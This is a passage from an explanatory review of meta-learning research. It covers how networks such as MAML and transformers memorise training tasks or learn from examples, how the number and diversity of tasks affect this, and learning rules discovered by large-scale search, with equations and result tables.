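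The penalty applies equally to stored answers and to general knowledge. The system memorises if β is too small, but a β that is too large prevents the network from retaining what it needs for any task. Yin and colleagues chose β by testing on a separate set of objects, so the method needs held-out tasks during development as well as for the final test.

The penalty doesn't apply to the starting values of the weights that the inner loop changes, so these could store answers if enough detail about the input reached them. In the classification tests, accuracy was near chance before the network saw a task's examples, which suggests that this didn't happen. An earlier version, which limited the information in the network's activity instead of its weights, sometimes failed. Yin and colleagues suspect that the network worked out the stored answer early and passed on only that answer, which contains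 too little information for the limit to block.

They also prove a bound on the error for new tasks. If errors run from 0 to 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{new-task error}\le\text{training error}+\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2(K-1)}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2(n-1)}}\right)\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}+\ln\tfrac{n(K+1)}{\delta}}$$

where *n* is the number of training tasks and *K* is the number of test examples in each. A smaller penalty term gives a tighter bound, which is a reason to expect the method to help. But with the 50 objects and 15 test pictures of the pose experiment, and δ = 0.05, the added term is already 0.90 when the weights store nothing. It exceeds 1 once $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ passes 2.2, less than the penalty for the single precise weight above. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about this experiment, and the case for the method rests on the measured results. It also assumes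 that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks.

### Adding randomness to the tasks

In *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020) change the tasks instead of limiting the network. Ordinary data augmentation alters the input and keeps the answer, for example by rotating a picture of a dog but still labelling it "dog". Rajendran and colleagues instead keep the input and use a random value ε, drawn for each task, to alter the answers in both the examples and the test. In pose prediction, they add the same random offset to every angle in a task.

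A network that recognises the object still doesn't know the offset, so it has to work it out from the examples. If each ε changes the answer in a different way, then

$$H(Y'\mid X)=H(Y\mid X)+H(\varepsilon)$$

where *H* measures uncertainty, *X* is the input, *Y* the original answer and *Y′* the altered one. Four equally likely offsets add two bits of uncertainty, which the network can remove only by using the examples. Rajendran and colleagues compare ε to an encryption key, and shuffling class labels works on the same principle.

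They tested how much of the benefit of shuffling comes from contradictory labels and how much from a greater variety of tasks. They trained MAML on MiniImagenet in three ways, with five classes per task and one example of each. The numbers of tasks follow from the 64 training classes:

| Training tasks | Number of different tasks | Accuracy on new classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups of five classes, fixed labels | about 12 | 30.2% |
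| The same groups, shuffled labels | about 1,440 | 42.7% |
| Any five classes, shuffled labels | about 915 million | 46.0% |

Shuffling labels within the same groups raised accuracy by 12.5 points, while mixing the classes freely added only another 3.3. Yin and colleagues also got a poor result from 342,732 combinations with fixed labels. Together, these results are strong evidence that contradictions between tasks matter more to MAML than the number of tasks.

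Rajendran and colleagues also separate memorisation from what they call learner overfitting, in which a system learns to use the examples, but in a way that works only on the training tasks. Two of their runs with fixed labels differed only in the random seed. In one, training accuracy was already high before the network used any examples. In the other, it rose after the network used them, but the network still did badly on new classes. Learner overfitting could also explain MAML's result with five examples per class in Yin and colleagues' experiments.

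Two other methods, prototypical networks and matching networks, classify a picture by comparing it with the labelled examples, so they can't memorise which label belongs to a class. As expected, shuffling labels within fixed groups made no difference to them. Mixing the classes freely still improved accuracy, from 32.5% to 37.2% for prototypical networks and from 33.8% to 39.8% for matching networks. This gain must come from variety, which reduces learner overfitting.

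Memorisation isn't inevitable even when one function solves every task. On Omniglot with five classes per task, MAML reached 98.1% accuracy on new characters with fixed labels, compared with 98.7% with full shuffling. Rajendran and colleagues attribute this to the large number of training characters. They also kept the version of each network that did best on a separate validation set, which may have been one from before memorisation became severe. Their result doesn't contradict that of Yin and colleagues, who used a harder problem with 20 classes per task.

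On pose prediction, Rajendran and colleagues found that part of the original gap came from a weak baseline. Removing weight decay reduced MAML's error from 5.39 to 3.74, and adding random offsets reduced it to 2.34. Yin and colleagues had reported 2.26 with the penalty. Rajendran and colleagues had difficulty reproducing that figure with the public code and the settings its developers suggested, but they say that some other setting may have been wrong. The penalty probably helps, but by less than the original comparison suggests.

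Too much randomness also stopped MAML from learning even the training tasks well. This happened when Rajendran and colleagues drew the offsets from a continuous range, so they used a few fixed offsets instead.

Later methods have produced small further gains on the same problem. *Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation* (2020) introduced MetaMix, which creates extra training data by blending existing examples, and reported lower errors than with the penalty alone. In *Hacking Task Confounder in Meta-Learning* (2023), plain MAML had an error of 3.11, MetaMix 2.43 and a new regularisation method 2.36. The confidence intervals for the last two are about ±0.20, so it's unclear which is better.

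Other researchers have tried to create the effect of contradictory tasks without changing the answers. When MAML memorises, its weights hardly change during the inner loop, so they stay nearly the same for every task. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava, 2021) therefore rewards the outer loop for pushing the adapted weights of different tasks apart, and reports a gain of about 36% in accuracy on Omniglot. But one function can still solve all the tasks, and a network could move its weights apart in ways that don't help it learn. Adding random offsets to the answers makes it harder for the network to keep memorising, because a stored answer is then wrong.

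Gogoi, Tiwari and Verma (2024), in *Perturbing the Gradient for Alleviating Meta Overfitting*, add random noise to the gradients so that training may end at a solution other than the memorised one. They don't give a strong reason why the noise should lead to a solution that uses the examples. They also propose retraining the system with feedback from a test task on which it has failed. This retraining may be useful in practice, but the test task is then no longer held out.

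### When ignoring the examples is the best policy

Gogoi and colleagues argue that when one function can solve all the training tasks, the memorising solution has the lowest training loss. On this view, an outer loop that finds this solution has optimised exactly what the developer specified. Lange and Sprekeler show with bandit tasks that ignoring new information can be the best policy even on new tasks, if gathering it takes up too much of the agent's lifetime.

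Their argument doesn't justify the failures in pose prediction, because a few-shot learner is given its examples and doesn't have to gather them. Yin and colleagues count memorisation as a fault only when the examples contain information needed for good answers and the system fails to use it. In pose prediction, a new object's reference position is such information.

The disagreement is mostly about which tasks a system should be judged on. If a factory handles the same 50 parts every day, a system that recognises each part and remembers its reference position is better than one that first needs 15 labelled pictures of the part. If the factory expects new parts, the system that remembers positions is badly designed, even though its training score is the same.

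Pan and colleagues describe a spectrum from relying on stored knowledge to relying on the current examples, with memorisation a problem only near the stored-knowledge end. Relying more on the examples can make a learner less accurate on its training tasks. In *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026), more varied training has this effect on one of two simple attention-based learners, though it improves that learner's accuracy on new tasks.

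### How much does MAML learn in its inner loop?

Shuffled labels force a network to use the examples, but not to learn much from them. If the network can already tell the new classes apart, it only needs the examples to work out which label goes with which class. There are 120 ways to assign five labels to five classes, so finding the right one takes about seven bits of information.

Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, tested whether MAML works this way. They trained it normally on MiniImagenet, with shuffled labels, and then froze some layers during the inner loop on new tasks. The network had four layers that extract features from the picture and a final layer, the head, that turns those features into a label. With all four feature layers frozen, accuracy fell only from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five.

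The features barely changed even when Raghu and colleagues let the inner loop update them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between a feature layer's activity before and after the inner loop was above 0.9, while the head's was below 0.5. The pattern was the same a third of the way through training.

They then left the feature layers out of the inner loop during training as well, a method they call ANIL (almost no inner loop). ANIL reached 46.7% and 61.5% on the same two tests. In a final version, they removed the head after training and gave each new picture the label of the examples whose features were most similar to its own. This version reached 48.0% and 62.2% with no gradient steps on the new task.

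ANIL also worked for a simulated cheetah that had to run either forwards or backwards. ANIL's average reward was 363, compared with 170 for MAML, although its inner loop changed only the last layer. This supports the suspicion that the running robots of Finn and colleagues had learned most of the skill they needed during meta-training.

MAML had not memorised its training tasks in these experiments, since it still needed the examples and its features worked for classes it had never seen. But most of the learning had happened in the outer loop, which found good features, and the inner loop mainly attached labels to them. Of the three outcomes set out at the start, this is prior knowledge of one family of tasks.

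MAML's features were better than those from ordinary training. With one example per class and the comparison method that uses no head, they reached 48.4% accuracy, compared with 39.7% for features from a standard classifier trained on all 64 classes and 32.9% for those from an untrained network. A network trained on all the tasks at once, with no inner loop and one shared head, reached 26.5%. This was worse than the untrained network, probably because the shuffled labels gave it contradictory answers that it had no way to resolve.

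Raghu and colleagues note that they mainly studied standard benchmarks, where the new classes resemble the training classes. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2020), in *BOIL*, doubted that reused features would be enough when the new tasks are less similar. Their method does the opposite of ANIL. It freezes the head during the inner loop, so the network can learn a task only by changing its features. These are some of their results with one example per class, where guessing scores 20%:

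| Training classes | Test classes | MAML | ANIL | BOIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniImagenet | MiniImagenet | 47.4% | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| Cars | Cars | 45.3% | 46.8% | 56.8% |
| Birds | Cars | 32.2% | 33.1% | 35.4% |
| Cars | MiniImagenet | 27.0% | 28.7% | 33.7% |

BOIL's advantage is small on MiniImagenet but much larger when the task is to distinguish types of car, or when the system trains on cars and is tested on everyday objects. The features that MAML reuses on MiniImagenet are therefore not the best ones for every problem. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their settings suited BOIL better than the other methods, but say that BOIL still did better when they tuned each method separately.

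The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. BOIL also reuses its early and middle layers, and mainly changes the later ones. Raghu and colleagues show that MAML doesn't need to change its features on standard benchmarks, while Oh and colleagues show that a system trained to change them can do better, especially outside those benchmarks. *Meta-ticket* (2022), which reviews both, concludes that feature reuse may not be the best strategy for generalising to new kinds of task. But changing the features doesn't remove the difficulty of generalising to them. BOIL scored 16 points lower on everyday objects after training on cars than after training on everyday objects.

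### Task diversity and adaptation in recent work

*Meta-probabilistic Modeling* (2026) describes models that learn to separate the objects in a picture. They performed worse as the training pictures contained fewer kinds of object, although one type of model was fairly stable. This result fits the usual advice to make training tasks more diverse.

*Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (2026) complicates that advice. It compares sampling all training tasks equally often with giving less weight to groups of very similar tasks. Performance depended more on how closely the training tasks resembled the test tasks than on diversity alone. Diversity therefore helps most when it brings the training tasks closer to the tasks the system will face. A good result on test tasks that resemble the training tasks is weak evidence of a general ability to learn.

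The same question arises with *METTA* (2026), which adds a long-term memory to a reinforcement learner. On Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, it outperformed other methods by up to about 40% in success rate on families of tasks it had not trained on, a harder test than new examples from a familiar family. *METTA* also argues that its internal representations show a sign of generalisation beyond memorisation because they group tasks by family. That evidence is weaker, because a system that stored one solution per family and used experience only to choose between them could show the same grouping. The representations also place the new tasks near related training tasks, so the new families may not be very different from the old ones.

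A more direct check is to test a system with and without what it has learned from the current task, as Yin and colleagues did. *Online Task Adaptation via Self-Organisation* (2026) does this on new groups of five classes, testing each model with its fast memory empty and again after one pass through 2,500 labelled pictures. It also trains a similar network from scratch on the same pictures, without the fast memory. Comparing the two shows whether the meta-learned system learns more from the same data.

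A system that keeps updating a memory after training can also memorise its tasks. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes a language model that repeatedly revised its memory while solving puzzles that all required the same kind of strategy. It still did well on exact repeats of those puzzles, but its performance collapsed on simple variations.

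## How the number of training tasks changes what transformers learn

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence and, at each position, can retrieve information from all earlier positions. Today's large language models are transformers trained to predict what comes next in a text.

Researchers can turn such a network into a meta-learner by filling each training sequence with examples of one task. The outer loop is ordinary training, which sets the weights. The inner loop takes place as the network processes a sequence with its weights fixed. The network can store the training tasks in its weights and use the examples, at most, to identify which of those tasks a sequence contains. Alternatively, it can infer the task from the examples, which also works on tasks that were not in the training data. The number of training tasks strongly affects which of these a transformer learns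 to do.

### From memorising to learning

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022), Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues made large numbers of tasks from a single set of images. Each task had its own random projection, which replaced every pixel with a randomly weighted sum of all the pixels, and its own random reassignment of the ten labels. An image of a 3 might have the label 7 in one task and 0 in another. The transformer received about 100 images in a row and had to predict each label before seeing the correct one.

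Shuffled labels usually make tasks mutually exclusive, but not here, because all the images in a task have gone through the same projection. A network that can identify the projection from one image can determine which labels apply from that image alone.

Kirsch and colleagues compared each network's accuracy on the first and last images of a sequence to find out what it had learned. Networks trained on few tasks did well from the first image and didn't improve, so they had memorised the tasks. Networks trained on more tasks improved during the sequence, but only on tasks from their training, which suggests that they used the examples to identify a task they had already learned. Networks trained on still more tasks also improved on new projections of the same images, and on pictures of clothing when they had trained only on digits.

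The last change required at least 8,192 (2¹³) tasks and a large enough network. An ordinary classifier, which processes one image at a time, had to be proportionally larger to fit more tasks, and it never generalised to new ones.

Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. Kirsch and colleagues trained a small transformer 32 times at each of several task counts. At around 6,000 tasks, some runs found a general learning method, others memorised, and almost none fell in between. Lange and Sprekeler saw the same kind of split in networks trained on bandit tasks.

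How well a network learned depended more on the size of its memory than on its number of weights. A standard recurrent network compresses what it has learned from a sequence into one fixed-length list of numbers, while a transformer keeps separate information about each example. When Kirsch and colleagues varied the memory size of several architectures, those with equally large memories learned about equally well, even when their numbers of weights differed greatly. This fits Kirsch and Schmidhuber's argument that ordinary recurrent meta-learners have too little memory for learning new tasks.

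The following scores are for the 100th image, after meta-training on scrambled digits. Guessing would score 10%.

| Method | Digits | Clothing | Japanese characters | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 25.4% | 28.1% | 18.1% | 12.1% |
| MAML | 53.7% | 48.4% | 36.3% | 17.4% |
| Transformer | 73.7% | 62.2% | 53.4% | 19.4% |
| VSML (one learning rule at every connection) | 79.0% | 68.5% | 54.7% | 24.1% |

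The transformer performed nearly as well as VSML without a shared learning rule, so training on a wide range of tasks can largely replace a built-in constraint. It still learned little about photographs from 99 examples. When its inputs came from a network already trained on photographs, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to about 45%, and it could still learn other kinds of image. A general learner can therefore benefit from a pretrained network without losing its generality.

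A large number of tasks also made training harder. With 65,536 tasks, the loss hardly changed for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. During this plateau, the network memorised slight regularities in its training data and got worse on new tasks. Kirsch and colleagues eliminated the plateau by giving a fraction of the training sequences the same label assignment. The network first memorised that assignment and then learned from examples, even when most of the sequences shared the assignment.

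### Two predictors for the same problem

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used a problem where they could calculate what the best possible learner would do, which nobody can do with images. Each task is a list of eight weights **w**. An example consists of eight random numbers **x** and the answer $y=\mathbf w^{\mathsf T}\mathbf x+\varepsilon$, where ε is noise with variance σ² = 0.25. The network gets up to 16 examples per sequence. They drew *M* training tasks from a standard normal distribution and used only those throughout training.

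A Bayesian who believes that only these *M* tasks exist would average them, giving more weight to the ones that fit the examples so far:

$$\hat{\mathbf w}_{\text{mem}}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\,\mathbf w^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}},\qquad E_i=\sum_{j}\big(y_j-\mathbf w^{(i)\mathsf T}\mathbf x_j\big)^2$$

$E_i$ is the total squared error of task *i* on those examples. No other predictor has a lower expected loss on the training tasks. A Bayesian who knows that tasks come from the whole normal distribution would use ridge regression, a standard method that fits a line to the data while pulling its weights towards zero:

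$$\hat{\mathbf w}_{\text{ridge}}=\big(\mathbf X^{\mathsf T}\mathbf X+\sigma^2\mathbf I\big)^{-1}\mathbf X^{\mathsf T}\mathbf y$$

Here **X** and **y** contain the inputs and answers seen so far, and **I** is the identity matrix. The formula contains no training tasks.

A case with a single weight shows the difference. Suppose that there are two training tasks, *w* = −1 and *w* = 1, and that every example has *x* = 1 and happens to contain no noise. The two methods then estimate *w* as follows:

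| Examples seen | New task (*w* = 0.5), memorising | New task, ridge | Training task (*w* = 1), memorising | Training task, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

On the training task, the memorising predictor is almost exactly right after one example, while ridge regression needs many. Further examples only make the memorising predictor put more weight on the wrong answer when the task is new. Its estimates respond to the data, so testing only on training tasks would make it look like the faster learner.

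With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorising predictor. As the number of tasks grew, they behaved more like ridge regression and did better on new tasks, but their loss on the training tasks was higher than the memorising predictor's.

Raventós and colleagues then gave the networks more data from the same tasks. With fewer tasks, this encouraged memorisation, but somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks the effect reversed, and more data made the network behave more like ridge regression. The networks had plenty of opportunity to memorise. In the basic version of the experiment, a network trained on 32,768 tasks saw each of them about 3,900 times, with fresh examples each time.

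At this threshold, the memorising predictor would still do much worse than ridge regression on new tasks, so the transformers weren't memorising so many tasks that the two methods gave the same answers. Raventós and colleagues also tested a version of the predictor that replaced each stored task with a cloud of similar tasks. The transformer did better even when they chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks, so approximate memorisation doesn't explain the result either.

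The threshold depends on the network and the problem. For a smaller transformer, it was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Weight decay lowered the threshold but made performance worse. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of weights per task doubled, from about 16,000 tasks with 8 weights to 33,000 with 16 and 66,000 with 32. This increase is modest compared with the exponential growth in the number of tasks that would be needed to cover the whole space evenly. None of these figures carries over to another setting, and neither does the figure of ten tasks that was enough for Chalmers's simple learning rules.

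All the new tasks came from the same normal distribution as the training tasks, and were new in that the network had never met their particular weights. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, also used linear functions but varied how widely the training tasks were spread rather than how many there were. Transformers trained on a narrow spread learned in context only within the range of their training tasks, while those trained on a wider spread could learn tasks from the entire space. A developer who considers only the number of tasks could therefore get a learner that works in just one region of that space.

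### Why one solution wins

The memorising predictor has the lowest training loss, yet training sometimes produces ridge regression instead. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off between fit and complexity. The memorising predictor is more complex because it needs a description of every training task, while ridge regression needs only the formula.

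They treat a network's behaviour as a weighted average of the two predictors. After *N* training steps on *D* tasks, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,(L_G-L_M)-\ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\big)$$

where $L_G$ and $L_M$ are the losses of the generalising and memorising predictors on the training tasks, and $K_G$ and $K_M$ measure their complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the trained networks.

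Early in training the second term dominates, which favours the simpler, general solution. The first term grows with *N*, and memorising takes over once it exceeds the second. Adding tasks delays this switch by making the memorising predictor more complex and shrinking its advantage in loss. Suppose, for illustration, that α = 0.5 and that adding tasks doubles the complexity term and halves the difference in loss. The switch then comes 16 times later.

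The formula closely matched transformers' behaviour in regression, classification and estimating the mix of coloured balls in an urn. With three fitted constants, it predicted the networks' outputs both in the settings Wurgaft and colleagues used for fitting and in settings they did not. This is good evidence for the trade-off when two predictors account for nearly all of a network's behaviour. It is weaker evidence for the particular measure of complexity because, as the researchers acknowledge, a program that compresses well may still be hard for a transformer to implement.

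Wider networks memorised more, and the formula gave them a smaller penalty for complexity. Raventós and colleagues also found that enlarging their small transformer raised its threshold. Kirsch and colleagues, however, needed large networks to get any general learning. These results are compatible if a network needs a certain capacity to carry out a learning method, and any capacity beyond that makes it easier to store tasks.

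Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, add that how fast each solution forms matters. Their tasks were Markov chains, random sequences in which the chances of each next symbol depend only on the current one. Each chain used ten symbols, so it had a table of 100 probabilities. A network can predict any chain by counting what followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence. If the chain was in its training set, the network can instead recognise it and look up its stored probabilities, which works with a shorter sequence.

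Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains learned to recognise those chains without ever learning to count transitions, while networks trained on more learned to count first. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks, identical except for their random seeds, on 94 chains. Some soon learned to count and others never did.

Two interventions showed that this threshold depends on how fast the network learns to count compared with how fast it memorises the training chains. Slowing down only the part of the network that learns to count roughly doubled the threshold, although the network could still represent the same solutions. Speeding up memorisation by giving the network each chain's identity raised the threshold tenfold.

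Some networks trained on more than 94 chains counted at first but later switched to stored probabilities. Gibson and colleagues estimate that networks trained on fewer than about 7,000 chains would eventually switch, and that networks trained on more would keep counting because they can't store so many tables. They extrapolated this limit from how quickly the time before switching grew with the number of chains, but a second method gave a similar estimate of about 5,000. In a simplified model, removing one layer from the part that turns a chain's identity into predictions cut the limit by a factor of ten.

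Gibson and colleagues also observed recognition inside a network. A memorising network condenses the sequence into an internal summary of which chain produced it. When they replaced this summary with one from a different chain, the network predicted with the other chain's probabilities, even though its input had not changed. Few of the tests described so far distinguish so directly between recognising a stored task and learning a new one.

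Other mathematical models explain parts of the same pattern. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) calculates how much data a model needs before it specialises in its training distribution. The model's excess loss, meaning its loss above the best achievable level, is roughly half the number of parameters in the process that generated the data, divided by the number of training tokens (pieces of text or other symbols). At ten tokens per parameter, the excess loss would be about 0.05. If each extra task adds parameters to that process, a model trained on more tasks needs more data to specialise. In one of the simple problems in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, the predicted crossover between memorising and generalising was at about 40 tasks, and the crossover in experiments was between 24 and 48.

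### Does in-context learning fade?

If memorising eventually has the lower loss, a network could lose its ability to learn from examples simply because training continues. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reported this for image classification. The ability rose, peaked and then disappeared while the training loss kept falling, so a developer who monitored only the loss would have missed the decline. Previous experiments had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, so the ability had looked permanent.

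Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied the change in a smaller network. Each sequence showed two handwritten characters with their labels, then a new picture of one of them. Each of the 12,800 character classes kept the same label throughout training, so the network could label the new picture either by using the examples in the sequence or by remembering the label from training.

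To test whether the network was following the examples or recalling labels from training, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the test sequences. Early in training, the network followed the examples and gave the swapped label. Later, it gave the label it had learned in training. It was using its memory to choose between the two labels in the sequence, and it did hardly better than chance when the correct label was missing.

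The two strategies competed for the first of the network's two layers but shared the second. This helps explain why learning from examples appears at all, even though another strategy eventually replaces it. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels in every sequence, so that a network could predict them only from the examples, a new network learned very slowly. It learned much faster when they gave it the second layer of a network trained on fixed labels. Kirsch and colleagues had also shortened training by making some labels predictable. Some fixed labels can therefore help a network start learning from examples.

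Singh and colleagues made in-context learning persist by making one of the two labelled pictures identical to the picture the network had to label, instead of another drawing of the same character. A larger, 12-layer transformer also showed no sign of losing the ability. However, a network can solve this version by finding the identical picture and copying its label, which is less than most people mean by learning a task. *Contrast Matters* (2026) found a related problem in language models fine-tuned with examples in their input. Training with examples very similar to the target led to more blind copying, while randomly chosen examples made in-context learning decline quickly. A mixture of similar and dissimilar examples avoided much of this.

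Architecture also affects how much transformers rely on the examples. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reproduced the fading on handwritten characters with fixed labels. Transformers that gained layers during training, or that ran the same layers repeatedly, relied more on the examples than a standard network of the same depth did.

Methods much simpler than a transformer behave similarly. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) used kernel regression, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity and learns no internal features. With only 16 training tasks, the model first learned the average task, then a solution that worked on new tasks, and finally the training tasks themselves. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), training on too few prompts made performance on new tasks worse, without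 any temporary improvement.

What happens with many tasks is less clear. Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller transformer for two million steps, and above the threshold it kept getting closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute that this holds in general, because in their urn task even networks with many training tasks drifted slowly towards memorising. The upper limit that Gibson and colleagues propose could reconcile the two results, if the drifting networks still had enough capacity to store their tasks. No finite experiment can show whether a switch to memorising will never happen or will happen much later, though the difference may not matter to a developer with a fixed training budget.

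### Language agents that try again

Some recent work trains language models to improve over several attempts at a task, much as RL² did with small recurrent networks. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) introduced LaMer, a method that trains agents to explore and to learn from feedback while they are in use. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, it improved performance by 11% on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, by 14% on MineSweeper and by 19% on Webshop, a simulated online shop. Jiang and colleagues also report that it generalised better to harder and previously unseen tasks.

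The results on unseen tasks matter more here, but a higher final score alone doesn't show whether the agent learned more between attempts or did better on the first. A language model's pretraining text also probably included descriptions of Sokoban and MineSweeper, so an environment left out of the reinforcement learning may not be new to the model.

*Meta-TTL* (2026) makes it easier to see what an agent carries forward. An agent attempts the same task several times, and the environment resets before each attempt. Between attempts, a second model reads the record so far and writes new instructions for the agent, which are all the agent keeps. The outer loop improves the prompt that tells the second model how to write these instructions. Because this prompt is ordinary text, a reader can check whether it contains general advice, such as keeping only facts that an earlier attempt has confirmed,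 or answers to particular tasks. Neither model's weights can be checked this way, so they could still give the agent a head start that a reader wouldn't see.

### From counted tasks to language

In all the synthetic experiments, the researchers knew how many tasks there were and could draw new ones at will. Neither is possible with a language model. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks or how to measure their diversity. A thousand customer complaints could count as one task, as a thousand, or as examples of several tasks at once, such as judging tone and identifying products. Researchers therefore cannot say whether a language model is above or below a threshold of 8,192 or 32,768 tasks.

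*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of the evidence on training diversity, notes that this evidence comes from settings narrower than in-context learning in general. The networks are small, each sequence contains one clearly defined task, and the training tasks are usually equally common. In ordinary text, some patterns appear millions of times and others once. A language model might well memorise the common patterns and rely on the context for the rest, in which case no single threshold would describe its behaviour.

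The experiments show that ordinary training to predict what comes next can produce a general learning method, even when a memorising solution would have a lower loss. They also show that more data from the same tasks can make a model worse at learning new ones. Both are possibilities to test for in language models, but the synthetic results don't show how often either occurs there.

Testing for them is difficult because it is hard to confirm that a held-out task is really new to the model. A search of the training text can find exact copies of a test question, but it may miss the same problem in other words, in another language or with different numbers. In the regression problem, a task with *w* = 0.5 is clearly not one of the two training tasks, but nobody has a comparable way to measure how far a new legal question is from all the legal questions on the internet.

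Swapping labels, as Singh and colleagues did, avoids part of this difficulty. An experimenter can give a language model examples in which positive reviews are labelled "negative" and negative reviews "positive", then test whether it follows the examples or the usual meanings of the words. The usual answer is now wrong, so the experimenter doesn't need to know whether the model was trained on similar reviews. If the model follows the examples, they have overridden an association it learned in training. It may still have done so by recognising label reversal as a familiar pattern, so a stronger test would use a new random rule for each sequence. The model then has to infer the rule from the examples, though it may still use prior knowledge about which kinds of rule are likely.

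## Learning algorithms and agents selected at large scale

Chalmers's outer loop set 35 bits, and the best rule it found had been known since 1960. Researchers now run the same kind of search on thousands of processors, and some of the resulting algorithms compete with the best human designs. Because such a search takes so much computation, its result is mainly useful if it works on tasks that the search didn't include.

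### Discovered reinforcement-learning rules

An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm contains a formula for how an agent should change after each experience. In DQN, a standard algorithm, a network estimates the future reward of every action. Training moves each estimate towards the reward that the agent received plus the estimated value of the state it reached. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) replaced such formulas with a neural network in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, which appeared in *Nature*. Their method, DiscoRL, works as follows:

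1. Many agents, each in its own environment, output probabilities for their actions together with some further predictions. Nobody specifies in advance what all of these predictions mean.
2. A shared "meta-network" reads each agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and produces a target for its outputs.
3. Each agent adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets.
4. The outer loop estimates how well the agents now perform, and changes the meta-network so that following its targets leads to more reward.

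In slightly simplified form, one step of the inner loop is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\mathrm{Opt}\big(\theta_t,\;U_\eta(\tau_t,r_t)\big)$$

where θ is the agent's weights, τ its recent experience and predictions, *r* a memory that the rule keeps while the agent learns, and η the weights of the meta-network. Opt is the procedure that changes the agent's weights.

The outer loop sets only η. A new agent starts with fresh weights, so it can't inherit a strategy for any game. The rule doesn't take the screen as input, so it can't depend on what a game looks like. It could still suit the games used for selection, for example by working best with rewards of a certain size or frequency.

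The choice of training environments matters. In an earlier version of the idea, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) trained a rule only on toy environments and found that it could also learn Atari games, though they claimed only "non-trivial performance". DiscoRL's first rule, Disco57, was trained on 57 Atari games and also worked on two collections it had not been trained on, ProcGen and DMLab-30. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues then added both collections to the search to produce a second rule, Disco103. Because the new rule could no longer be tested on those collections as unseen environments, the team tested both rules on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the rules performed well in unseen environments with very different observations and actions, and that rules improved as the training environments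 became more numerous, diverse and complex.

Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, asked whether the search needs human-designed games at all. In each of his games, a random neural network calculates the next state from the current state and the agent's action. A second random network picks a preferred action for every state, and a third scores the state that follows. The reward is

$$r_t=-\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1\{a_t\neq\pi(s_t)\}+\tfrac12 f(s_{t+1})$$

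so the agent loses half a point whenever its action $a_t$ differs from the preferred action $\pi(s_t)$, and gains or loses up to half a point for the next state. Gaspard kept only games in which a standard learner beat both the best constant action and the best repeating sequence of actions. He trained a DiscoRL-style rule on 16 of them, then used it to train new agents on six human-designed games. The table gives the average score after four million steps:

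| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.42 | 3.48 | 1.55 | 9.18 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

A learning rule found using only random games did better than an untrained rule on every human-designed game, which is good evidence that the outer loop had found something general about learning. But the benefit was smaller on games less like those used in the search. On four generated games that the search had not used, GREMLIN's agents closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. On the human-designed games, they closed only 43% of the gap between the untrained rule and DQN on average. The result also comes from a single search, and agents' scores sometimes differed greatly. On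 Space Invaders, three of the five agents scored over 270 and the other two scored 19 and 34.

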